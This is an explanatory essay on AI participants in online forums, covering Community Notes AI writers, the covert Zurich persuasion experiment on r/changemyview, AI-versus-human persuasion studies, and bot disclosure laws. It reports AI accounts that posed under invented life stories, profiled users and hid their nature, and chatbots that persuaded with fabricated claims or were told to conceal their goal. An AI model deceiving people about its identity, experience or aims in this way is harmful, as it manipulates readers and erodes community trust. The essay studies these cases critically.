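The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of past ratings, and whether the note is shown depends on the helpfulness term. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second find it helpful. That note gets 82 votes out of 100, while a second note that 70% of each group find helpful gets 70. A simple vote count would favor the first note, but the algorithm attributes most of that note's support to its slant. It estimates that a rater in the middle would have about a 50% chance of liking the first note and a 70% chance of liking the second.

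This protects readers from a note that only one side trusts, even when the sides differ because an AI wrote it. But it can't correct a bias that everyone shares. If left and right both believe a fluent AI note too easily, the note will appear to bridge their differences.

Community Notes rates notes from human and AI writers the same way, but AI writers face extra rules before and after the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written from inside the X team, describes these rules. A new AI writer must submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and a further check screens for notes that don't address the claim or that offer opinion. X marks the notes as AI-written. It then sets a daily quota based on the writer's hit rate, which is the number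 of notes raters accepted minus the number they rejected, divided by all the notes that enough people saw. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

These standards are hard to meet. Among notes with enough ratings, human writers have 10.4% accepted and 9.0% rejected, so their hit rate (accepted minus rejected) is about 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to the smallest list of candidate posts, since the larger lists require a hit rate of at least 5%, while a person may write on any post at any time. There is a good reason for the unequal treatment: a poor AI writer could waste thousands of ratings, compared with a few for a poor human writer.

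AI writers have done well so far, although the size of their lead depends on the comparison. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) analysed notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Raters' most common complaint about the AI notes was that the post didn't need one. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and right-leaning raters favoured them by a smaller margin. But X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

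Timing explains much of this apparent contradiction. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes. The algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

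The rating limits how much authority any single AI note can have, but not how many notes come from one source. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer, a single system built by X's team, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that carried one. If the system has a blind spot, it will recur across about half of the corrections on the platform. X's team also trained it on notes that raters had liked, so it may have learned to write what raters like as well as what is accurate.

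Without AI-written notes, many of these posts would probably have gone uncorrected, since the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) regarded AI note writers as a useful complement to their work but not a replacement. Capping any one system's share of the notes would reduce the risk from a shared blind spot but leave more posts uncorrected.

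### Experts and moderators

One could answer that forum members' opinions have never carried equal weight. A nurse's opinion counts for more than a plumber's in a health forum, and a moderator's counts for more in any forum. Communities manage this with ordinary rules. They check credentials and give verified experts a badge, ask experts to declare their interests, and let moderators mark which of their posts are official.

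Some of those rules, such as a ban on false credentials, suit AI participants unchanged. Badges work less well, because they assume that authority comes from a qualification somebody can check. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice in the style of an AI, a certified planner or an online community. They kept the recommendation the same but varied the label that named the source. Style shaped people's judgments more broadly than the label did, and people liked the planner's style best even without a label. An agent can write like a planner without claiming to be one, so withholding the badge removes only part of its authority.

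Human impostors can fake expertise too, but usually in one field, and a nurse who writes about tax law tends to sound less sure. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw as saying that AI "rarely says a subject is outside its area". Readers of a general forum therefore lose the hesitation they used to rely on to tell when an expert was writing outside their field.

The expectation that moderators make clear when an opinion is only personal applies best to an AI that the site itself runs. Grok belongs to X, the platform it answers on, so readers may reasonably wonder whether X endorses its judgments. A forum with its own assistant could settle that by marking the assistant's replies as unofficial.

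## Rules for argument when one side persuades better

Forums expect members to stay civil, give reasons and answer the point the other person made. Their rules for argument don't limit how persuasive a member may be or how many people one member may try to persuade. Forums hardly needed such limits for people, because most members argue about equally well and even an exceptionally good debater can only keep up with a few threads in an evening. An AI participant could change this by winning more of the arguments it joins or by joining far more of them.

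### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion and ask others to change their minds. According to the encyclopedia article *r/changemyview*, posters must reply to challengers within three hours and can award a delta (∆) to anyone who changes their view. Members regard deltas as an honour, and the forum shows each member's tally beside their name. Every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of it. The forum does not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots.

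Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that they started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 accounts kept posting. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* puts the total at 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

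*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes the method. Software selected new posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model it had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked a winner by knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

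The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time, so the team claimed that its replies succeeded three to six times as often.

Some of the accounts had invented life stories. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder also mentions accounts posing as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

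The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators told members in late April, in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and wrote that they would have refused permission. They had already complained to the university, partly because the team had switched from the values-based arguments its ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

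Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The team then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

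The researchers had argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. This is a real difficulty, but the moderators could point to OpenAI's less intrusive test of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and posted nothing to it.

### Why the deltas don't measure skill

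The AI accounts had advantages unrelated to the quality of their arguments. The largest was probably permission to lie. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that prohibited lying about facts but told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". In a thread about sexual abuse, for example, people naturally give more weight to a survivor's opinion. Willison suggests that the experiment may only show that debaters who can invent personal stories beat those who stick to the truth, regardless of who writes the messages.

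The Decoder thought the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition. If so, the generic replies did nearly as well without them, which would weaken Willison's objection considerably. But the draft never mentions invented identities, so readers can't tell which comments used one.

Profiling seems to have mattered less. The rates for personalised and generic replies were about one percentage point apart, and each has a margin of error of five or six points, so the difference could easily be chance.

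The comparison with the human average is also uneven, because each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes comments dashed off in a minute. But the team also compared its accounts with individual members. Even among members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, the generic replies would have ranked in the 96th percentile, so careless human comments can't explain the whole gap.

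The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the comparison rests on roughly 70 deltas. Over all 1,783 comments, which probably include follow-up replies, the rate was 7.7%. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the team didn't control for bots or trolls, so some of its accounts may have been persuading other AI accounts.

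The team also wrote that no user had raised concerns that its comments might be AI-generated. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, says in Community Signal's *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment* that he had recognised one of the accounts as a bot. He thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign and didn't report it.

### Human review and the word "bot"

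The researchers also claimed that they hadn't technically broken the rule against bots, because a person reviewed and posted every comment. This is somewhat plausible, since they posted only about 15 comments a day and somebody could have read each one properly. An operator who approves forty drafts a minute could not.

However, the reviewer did very little of what makes a person the participant when they post a chatbot's draft. Software chose which posts to answer, what to argue and which of the 16 drafts to use, and the reviewer only checked that the result was harmless. A bad argument also wouldn't have embarrassed anyone at the university, because the account was in an imaginary person's name. In its draft, the team calls the accounts "semi-automated".

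The forum's rule still covered the experiment because it bars undisclosed AI-generated content as well as bots, and the team admitted to the moderators that it had broken the part about AI-generated content. A rule that mentions only bots would leave a gap, which a forum could close by considering who chose the argument instead of who posted the comment. A program's comment would then not count as a member's just because a person approved it, but members could still use a chatbot to tidy up their own points. Moderators can't see who chose an argument, though, so the new wording would help mostly when the operator confesses, as this team did.

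### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persuasive skill. In four experiments, 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. All had consented to take part, but nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so researchers can get consent for such studies without revealing this. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had discussed a non-political topic.

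The researchers gave most of the human persuaders substantial help and strong incentives. The random laypeople could earn only a £10 bonus, but the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies everyone argued about. They and the tournament's top performers earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results.

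| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

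The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but the debaters' improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No layperson or debater had an estimated persuasive effect larger than the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

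The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. In the first experiment, it answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait as long as a debater would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims is what matters most. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. But the number of claims probably explains only part of the difference. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters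 but was only as persuasive as they were.

A typical forum member is closer in skill to the random laypeople than to a world champion. If the restricted AI did about as well as the coached debaters, it shifted opinions roughly twice as far as the random laypeople did, although the two groups were in different experiments. A forum that made agents write short posts would therefore reduce their advantage over most members but not remove it.

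### Why earlier studies found a tie

Six months earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies.

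Differences between the studies help reconcile the two findings. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which predate GPT-4. In seven of the comparisons, the AI wrote a single message, usually of under 200 words, so it couldn't answer objections or present much evidence. Similarly, the restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lost most of its advantage when it had to be brief. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their models to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, whereas one of the studies in Hölbling and colleagues' review tested storytelling.

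Hölbling and colleagues looked at the model, the format and the topic separately, and none explained the variation by itself. This isn't surprising with only 12 comparisons, but it means the case for reconciling the findings depends mostly on the experiment with the restricted AI.

*AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature*, in which chatbots changed people's political views. They did so by overwhelming people with information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring arguments to them. In the *Science* study, which Hackenburg co-wrote, the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

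In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

Models can persuade people without working out what those people want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, tried to talk a target into one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. In one experiment, the target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its goals. When the persuader had to find out those goals, o3 did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. When the targets were human, o3 beat the human persuaders, although its lead was clear only when it had information about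 the target's views from the start.

This fits the Zurich result, where profiling the poster added almost nothing. It also undermines the rule about answering the point, which assumes that people who want to change your mind have to engage with what you think.

### Skill multiplied by reach

A champion debater's skill was never much of a problem for a forum because the debater could only talk to a few people. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much reach can matter.

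A town of 10,000 voters is about to vote on a bike lane, and 5,100 of them oppose it. An operator's AI agent changes the vote of one in every 50 opponents it talks to. If it talks to all 5,100, 102 people switch and the bike lane wins by four votes. The agent holds 500 conversations at a time, each lasting 14 minutes, so it finishes in about two and a half hours. A volunteer on the same side is five times as persuasive, changing one vote in ten, but has only ten conversations a day and needs 102 days to change as many votes.

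The illustration is weak because it assumes that all 5,100 opponents agree to talk. If only one in 20 does, the agent changes about five votes and the bike lane still loses. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and acknowledge that 14 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get otherwise. Platforms also limit reach, as Reddit did by hiding 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts. The remaining accounts wrote about 0.2% of the forum's posts, so the experiment tested what individual AI comments could do but showed almost nothing about reach.

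The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments with political candidates, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. A campaign that wants to change opinions permanently would have to keep talking to people, which is easier with agents than with volunteers. Fading matters less when a campaign talks to people the day before a vote, because the effect only has to last until they vote.

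If both sides can get equally good agents, the agents may cancel each other out. Even then, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the models could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A forum's rules don't cover those decisions because they bind only its members.

### Persuasion in everyday chats

A forum would find it difficult to limit special rules to agents that set out to persuade, because models use persuasive techniques even when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations in which five models gave advice on subjects such as marketing, politics and mental health. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 highly rated human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

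The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is very broad. The most common technique, the appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones, but members of a debate forum are expected to appeal to logic. Longer replies also have more room for a technique. Because the users were simulated, the audit can't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

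The difference in style may matter more than the totals. People relied more than models on negative emotion and personal testimony, and a few used threats. Moderators have long experience spotting this kind of pressure, but a calm reply full of reasons and statistics doesn't look like pressure, and most argument rules encourage it.

### Which rules of argument still work

Civility transfers unchanged. It keeps a thread readable whoever is writing, and an agent can stay polite through forty replies.

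A rule against false claims also keeps its purpose, and it matters more when readers can't tell false claims from true ones, but it is hard to enforce. If a member needs five minutes to check a claim, checking a debater's three claims takes 15 minutes, while checking the AI's 37 takes about three hours. Few people will do that for a stranger's comment. The forum could amend the rule to limit each comment to three factual claims, each with a source. Most people would rarely notice the limit, but it would annoy the occasional member who writes long, careful posts, so moderators might allow exceptions for members with a good record.

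The rule against invented experience also works, but it needs clear wording. An r/changemyview moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. That reading is reasonable, although an invented Black man isn't an impersonation of anyone in particular. The forum could settle the matter by barring AI participants from claiming any experience of their own, as the opioid-recovery communities could, and it could also bar people from inventing theirs. The rule has to cover life stories explicitly. They didn't count as facts in the Zurich prompt, but someone who reads that a commenter was abused at 15 takes it as a fact.

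The rule "give reasons" works less well for AI participants. It still improves a thread by giving others something to examine, but a long list of reasons, like a long security report, is no longer evidence that its author made an effort.

Many debaters also treat an unanswered point as conceded. This custom fails badly with agents because an agent answers every point and can raise more than any person has time to answer, so it wins by default. A forum would do better to let each side pick the one objection it considers most serious and require the other side to answer only that.

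Common rules for argument don't cover profiling. Members have always been free to read someone's old posts before replying, but hardly anyone read a hundred of them to write one comment. The effort required protected members, as it did with paper court files in Surden's example, and a model removes that protection by doing the reading for them. A ban on automated profiling seems justified, but mainly to protect privacy, since the evidence that profiling wins arguments is weak.

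### The case for better arguments

People post on r/changemyview because they want someone to challenge their opinions, so a more persuasive participant arguably gives them more of what they came for. AI persuasion can also do good. Walter's *Using AI persuasion to reduce political polarization* reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy, by 20 percentage points in the first experiment, and that the effect lasted a month. Hackenburg and colleagues say that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with rich ones. They also note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI doesn't have to be perfect to improve on it.

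A debate forum is useful only to the extent that the better-supported side tends to win. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, extra persuasive power helps whoever has it, whether or not they are right. Human debaters can also win when they are wrong, but each can mislead only a few people at a time.

Whether an AI participant improves a debate therefore depends heavily on its accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A forum could admit agents based on their track record, much as Community Notes gives AI writers a larger quota when raters accept more of their notes. But it would have to measure accuracy separately from popularity, since the Zurich accounts earned many upvotes and deltas even though some of their life stories were false.

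An agent could damage a community's trust even if its arguments were accurate and sound. After the experiment, Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its mission if they didn't. People can already ask a chatbot in private for its best case against their opinion, but they can't learn from it whether another person with different life experience really disagrees with them.

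## Rules that require an AI to identify itself

On most forums, members can post for years under a pseudonym without revealing their age or occupation, and nobody regards this as lying. AI participants increasingly don't have this freedom, because disclosure rules require them, or whoever runs them, to say that they are AIs. These rules deliberately treat agents and people differently.

The usual reasons for protecting pseudonyms apply only weakly to agents. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) reviews the American cases, including *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring names and addresses on campaign leaflets. People may write under a pseudonym because they fear retaliation or ostracism, or want privacy. An agent has no job or neighbours to lose. Its operator may, but the agent can declare that it is an AI without naming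 the operator.

Readers of a pseudonymous account don't know who runs it, but they assume it belongs to a person, with one life to draw on and limited free time. Many of the rules in earlier sections depend on that assumption. If moderators know that an account is an agent, they can count it towards its operator's account limit, explain a rule to it only once, and delete any story it tells about being ill as a child. Wikipedia's named bot accounts help its editors in much the same way. Lawmakers, however, have mostly wanted disclosure to protect people from manipulation, and a label may not do that very well.

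### California's 2019 law

California's bot law took effect in July 2019 and was the first of its kind from a state legislature, according to the National Law Review. It counts an automated account as a bot only if people are responsible for none, or almost none, of what the account does and posts. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The ban applies only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

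Many AI accounts fall outside these conditions. The law may well apply to an operator's agent that argues for a bike lane before a referendum, but if the council will decide the matter, there is no election and the law doesn't stop the agent from posing as a resident. The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview sold nothing and sought no votes, so the law probably wouldn't have covered them either. An account also doesn't count as a bot if a person writes a fair share of its posts.

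Intent is probably the hardest condition to prove. If an operator gives a bot a human name and photograph but the bot describes a heater accurately, the operator has misled customers about the bot, though arguably not about the content of its posts. The law also rests on the assumption that somebody planned the deception. That was reasonable in 2018, when a script posed as a person only if its programmer had written it to do so. But an agent told to sell heaters might adopt a human name by itself, and a prosecutor would then have to prove that an operator who never read the posts intended to deceive.

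The law has no enforcement clause. The National Law Review expected California's Attorney General to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, and noted that private citizens have no right to sue. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, found that legislators had expected the state to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigations and prosecutions, apparently less than the cost of one full-time lawyer. Any cases the state may have brought since have attracted very little notice.

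A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the law's conditions about intent and purpose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). Anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could take for a human would have had to ensure that it identified itself as a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked and never misled people about what it was. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill in June, but a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) still listed the original ban as existing law.

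California has instead added duties for particular businesses. Operators of companion chatbots must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Under AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026 and effective the following January, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must do the same for customer service chatbots, and may never present one as human. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reports penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) also lists a new law on advertisements that prominently feature an AI-generated performer.

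Both chatbot laws depend on how the chatbot appears to customers, so nobody has to prove what an operator intended. This is an improvement for AI agents, but neither law covers an agent that a private individual sends to a forum.

### What the EU requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It mainly requires providers, roughly what this reference calls developers, to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents among the systems covered. The provider's intentions and the conversation's purpose don't matter, so the bike-lane agent would have to identify itself even if there were no referendum.

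*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) lists two exceptions. Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this would be obvious, in context, to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. A shop's chat window with a robot icon might qualify, but a forum account with a human name would not. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report a crime.

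This duty is hard to apply to agents. Someone who installs an AI shopping assistant knows it is an AI, but the people it writes to on a forum may not, and a notice on the user's screen doesn't help them. It is also less clear that an agent is interacting directly with someone when that person reads its post a week later than when the two are chatting.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so this duty now covers both old and new systems. Content already circulating in August needs no mark, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Forum readers can't see these marks, and rewriting text may remove them.

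Deployers, roughly the operators of AI systems, have separate duties. According to the European Commission, they must disclose content that includes deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. The exemption for reviewed text also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for it, which should make it harder for an operator to pass off cursory approval as review. The EU AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so if someone's personal agent argues about parking on their behalf, any duty to disclose falls on the provider.

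The EU postponed some other parts of the Act in July. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, but that the substance of the transparency duties didn't change. Gupta's *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

China gives platforms more responsibility for identifying AI-generated content. Under its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, services that generate content must add visible and hidden labels, and users who post such content must declare it. Platforms must then check uploads for hidden labels. If a platform finds none but detects other signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated content. This can expose operators who don't declare AI-generated posts, but platforms may also mark posts that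 people wrote unaided.

### Whether a label changes minds

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind of label. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

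Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human one). But the AI-labelled messages were about as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the label could have removed only a small part of their persuasive effect. Messages with the AI label persuaded people about one point less than messages with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

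A conversation might be different, because the AI can respond to each person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a campaign's position. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, including one to hide its persuasive goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an EU-style "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

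| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, but disclosing the instructions cut the effect roughly in half. The estimated effect of disclosure was negative on all 60 issues. People who saw the instructions also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

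The label's failure is less surprising given that 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. A provider might not need a label there under the EU's exception for obvious cases. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence about less obvious cases. Only 31% of their readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label was news to many people, but it still had no detectable effect.

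Neither experiment tested an AI that claims to have lived through something. Readers can judge an argument about student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a story about surviving abuse depends on the writer having lived it, so a label should matter far more there. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more human.

### What a disclosure should include

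A notice that only identifies the speaker as an AI therefore does little to protect people from persuasion. A better notice would also disclose whose interests the agent serves and what it is trying to do. The bike-lane agent's notice might read, "I am an AI agent working for the bike-lane campaign, and I have been asked to win your support."

A forum could treat people and AI agents more equally by requiring all paid advocates to state their purpose. The only requirement specific to AI would then be the label "AI agent". Lamo and Calo point out that the US Federal Trade Commission already requires celebrities and influencers to disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use the EU's rules on political advertising as their model because they require advertisements to name their sponsors, no matter who wrote them.

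The experiment doesn't show how well such a notice would work. Its card revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which alone could make people suspicious. A campaign that never gave such an order would have a milder notice, which might have a smaller effect. People might also stop noticing it after seeing it on many posts.

Less persuasion isn't always an improvement. The card didn't help people tell true claims from false ones, so they may have discounted both. Campaigns also have a reason to be vague, because people who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. A government could demand to see an agent's instructions, but a volunteer moderator usually can't. There may also be no instruction to disclose, since models use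 persuasive techniques even when they aren't told to persuade.

### Labels and human checks on platforms

Platforms can set their own disclosure rules without waiting for legislation. At the end of August 2026, Instagram said it would show posts from AI-generated influencers to fewer people if they don't clearly label their accounts (Bell, 2026, *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*). The policy doesn't penalise labelled AI personas, so it gives creators a reason to disclose their use of AI. Snapchat went further and stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed, Gupta reports, which gives creators a reason to hide how they made a video.

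Most of the platform rules that Gupta describes concern pictures, sound and video. TikTok, for example, requires labels on realistic AI-generated scenes but exempts scripts, captions and hashtags. An agent that takes part in a discussion mainly writes text, so these rules mostly don't apply to it.

Other platforms check the account instead of the content. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reported that in October X began asking accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity" to complete a liveness check. Reddit also verifies accounts that it suspects of being bots, though Gupta notes that it leaves rules on AI content to each community's moderators. An account's behaviour triggers these checks, so most people never have to take one.

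A liveness check shows that a living person is present at that moment, but not who writes the posts. An operator can pass it and then hand the account back to the agent. Running many accounts still takes more work with the checks in place. At two minutes each, 500 checks would take nearly 17 hours, and X could demand them again next month. But one person could pass all 500 unless the platform compared faces, which would require it to keep data that could identify its users.

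### Unmasking people by calling them bots

Lamo and Calo's main objection to disclosure laws is that enforcing them can expose people wrongly accused of running bots. They imagine an anonymous account that keeps criticising a local politician in replies to the politician's followers. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who has to find out who is behind the account. The operator faces charges if the account is a bot, and a person who wrote the posts themselves has to come forward and prove it. Either way, the critic loses their anonymity, even if they broke no law.

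In Stanford CIS's *Is that tweet from a human?*, Calo said that a law requiring bots to identify themselves "creates a tool to unmask people just by calling them bots". In 2019, people accused of being bots could usually clear themselves by holding a conversation, since bots were bad at it. Lamo and Calo correctly warned that this wouldn't last.

Blanket disclosure rules would also cover harmless or valuable speech. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, an account whose readers may enjoy not knowing whether a program writes its tiny stories. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that people who rely on voice-to-text programs could end up with a bot label on their own words. Labeling every AI account would also let a platform or a foreign government block them all at once. Lamo and Calo would therefore limit disclosure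 laws to particular kinds of bot and particular harms.

The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410 replied to some of the free-speech objections by arguing that a duty to disclose doesn't restrict what a bot may talk about, that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and that an autonomous AI's output is only loosely connected to any person's speech. This is a reasonable defence of requiring an agent to identify itself as an AI, but it doesn't help the anonymous critic, who is a person and so has no AI status to disclose.

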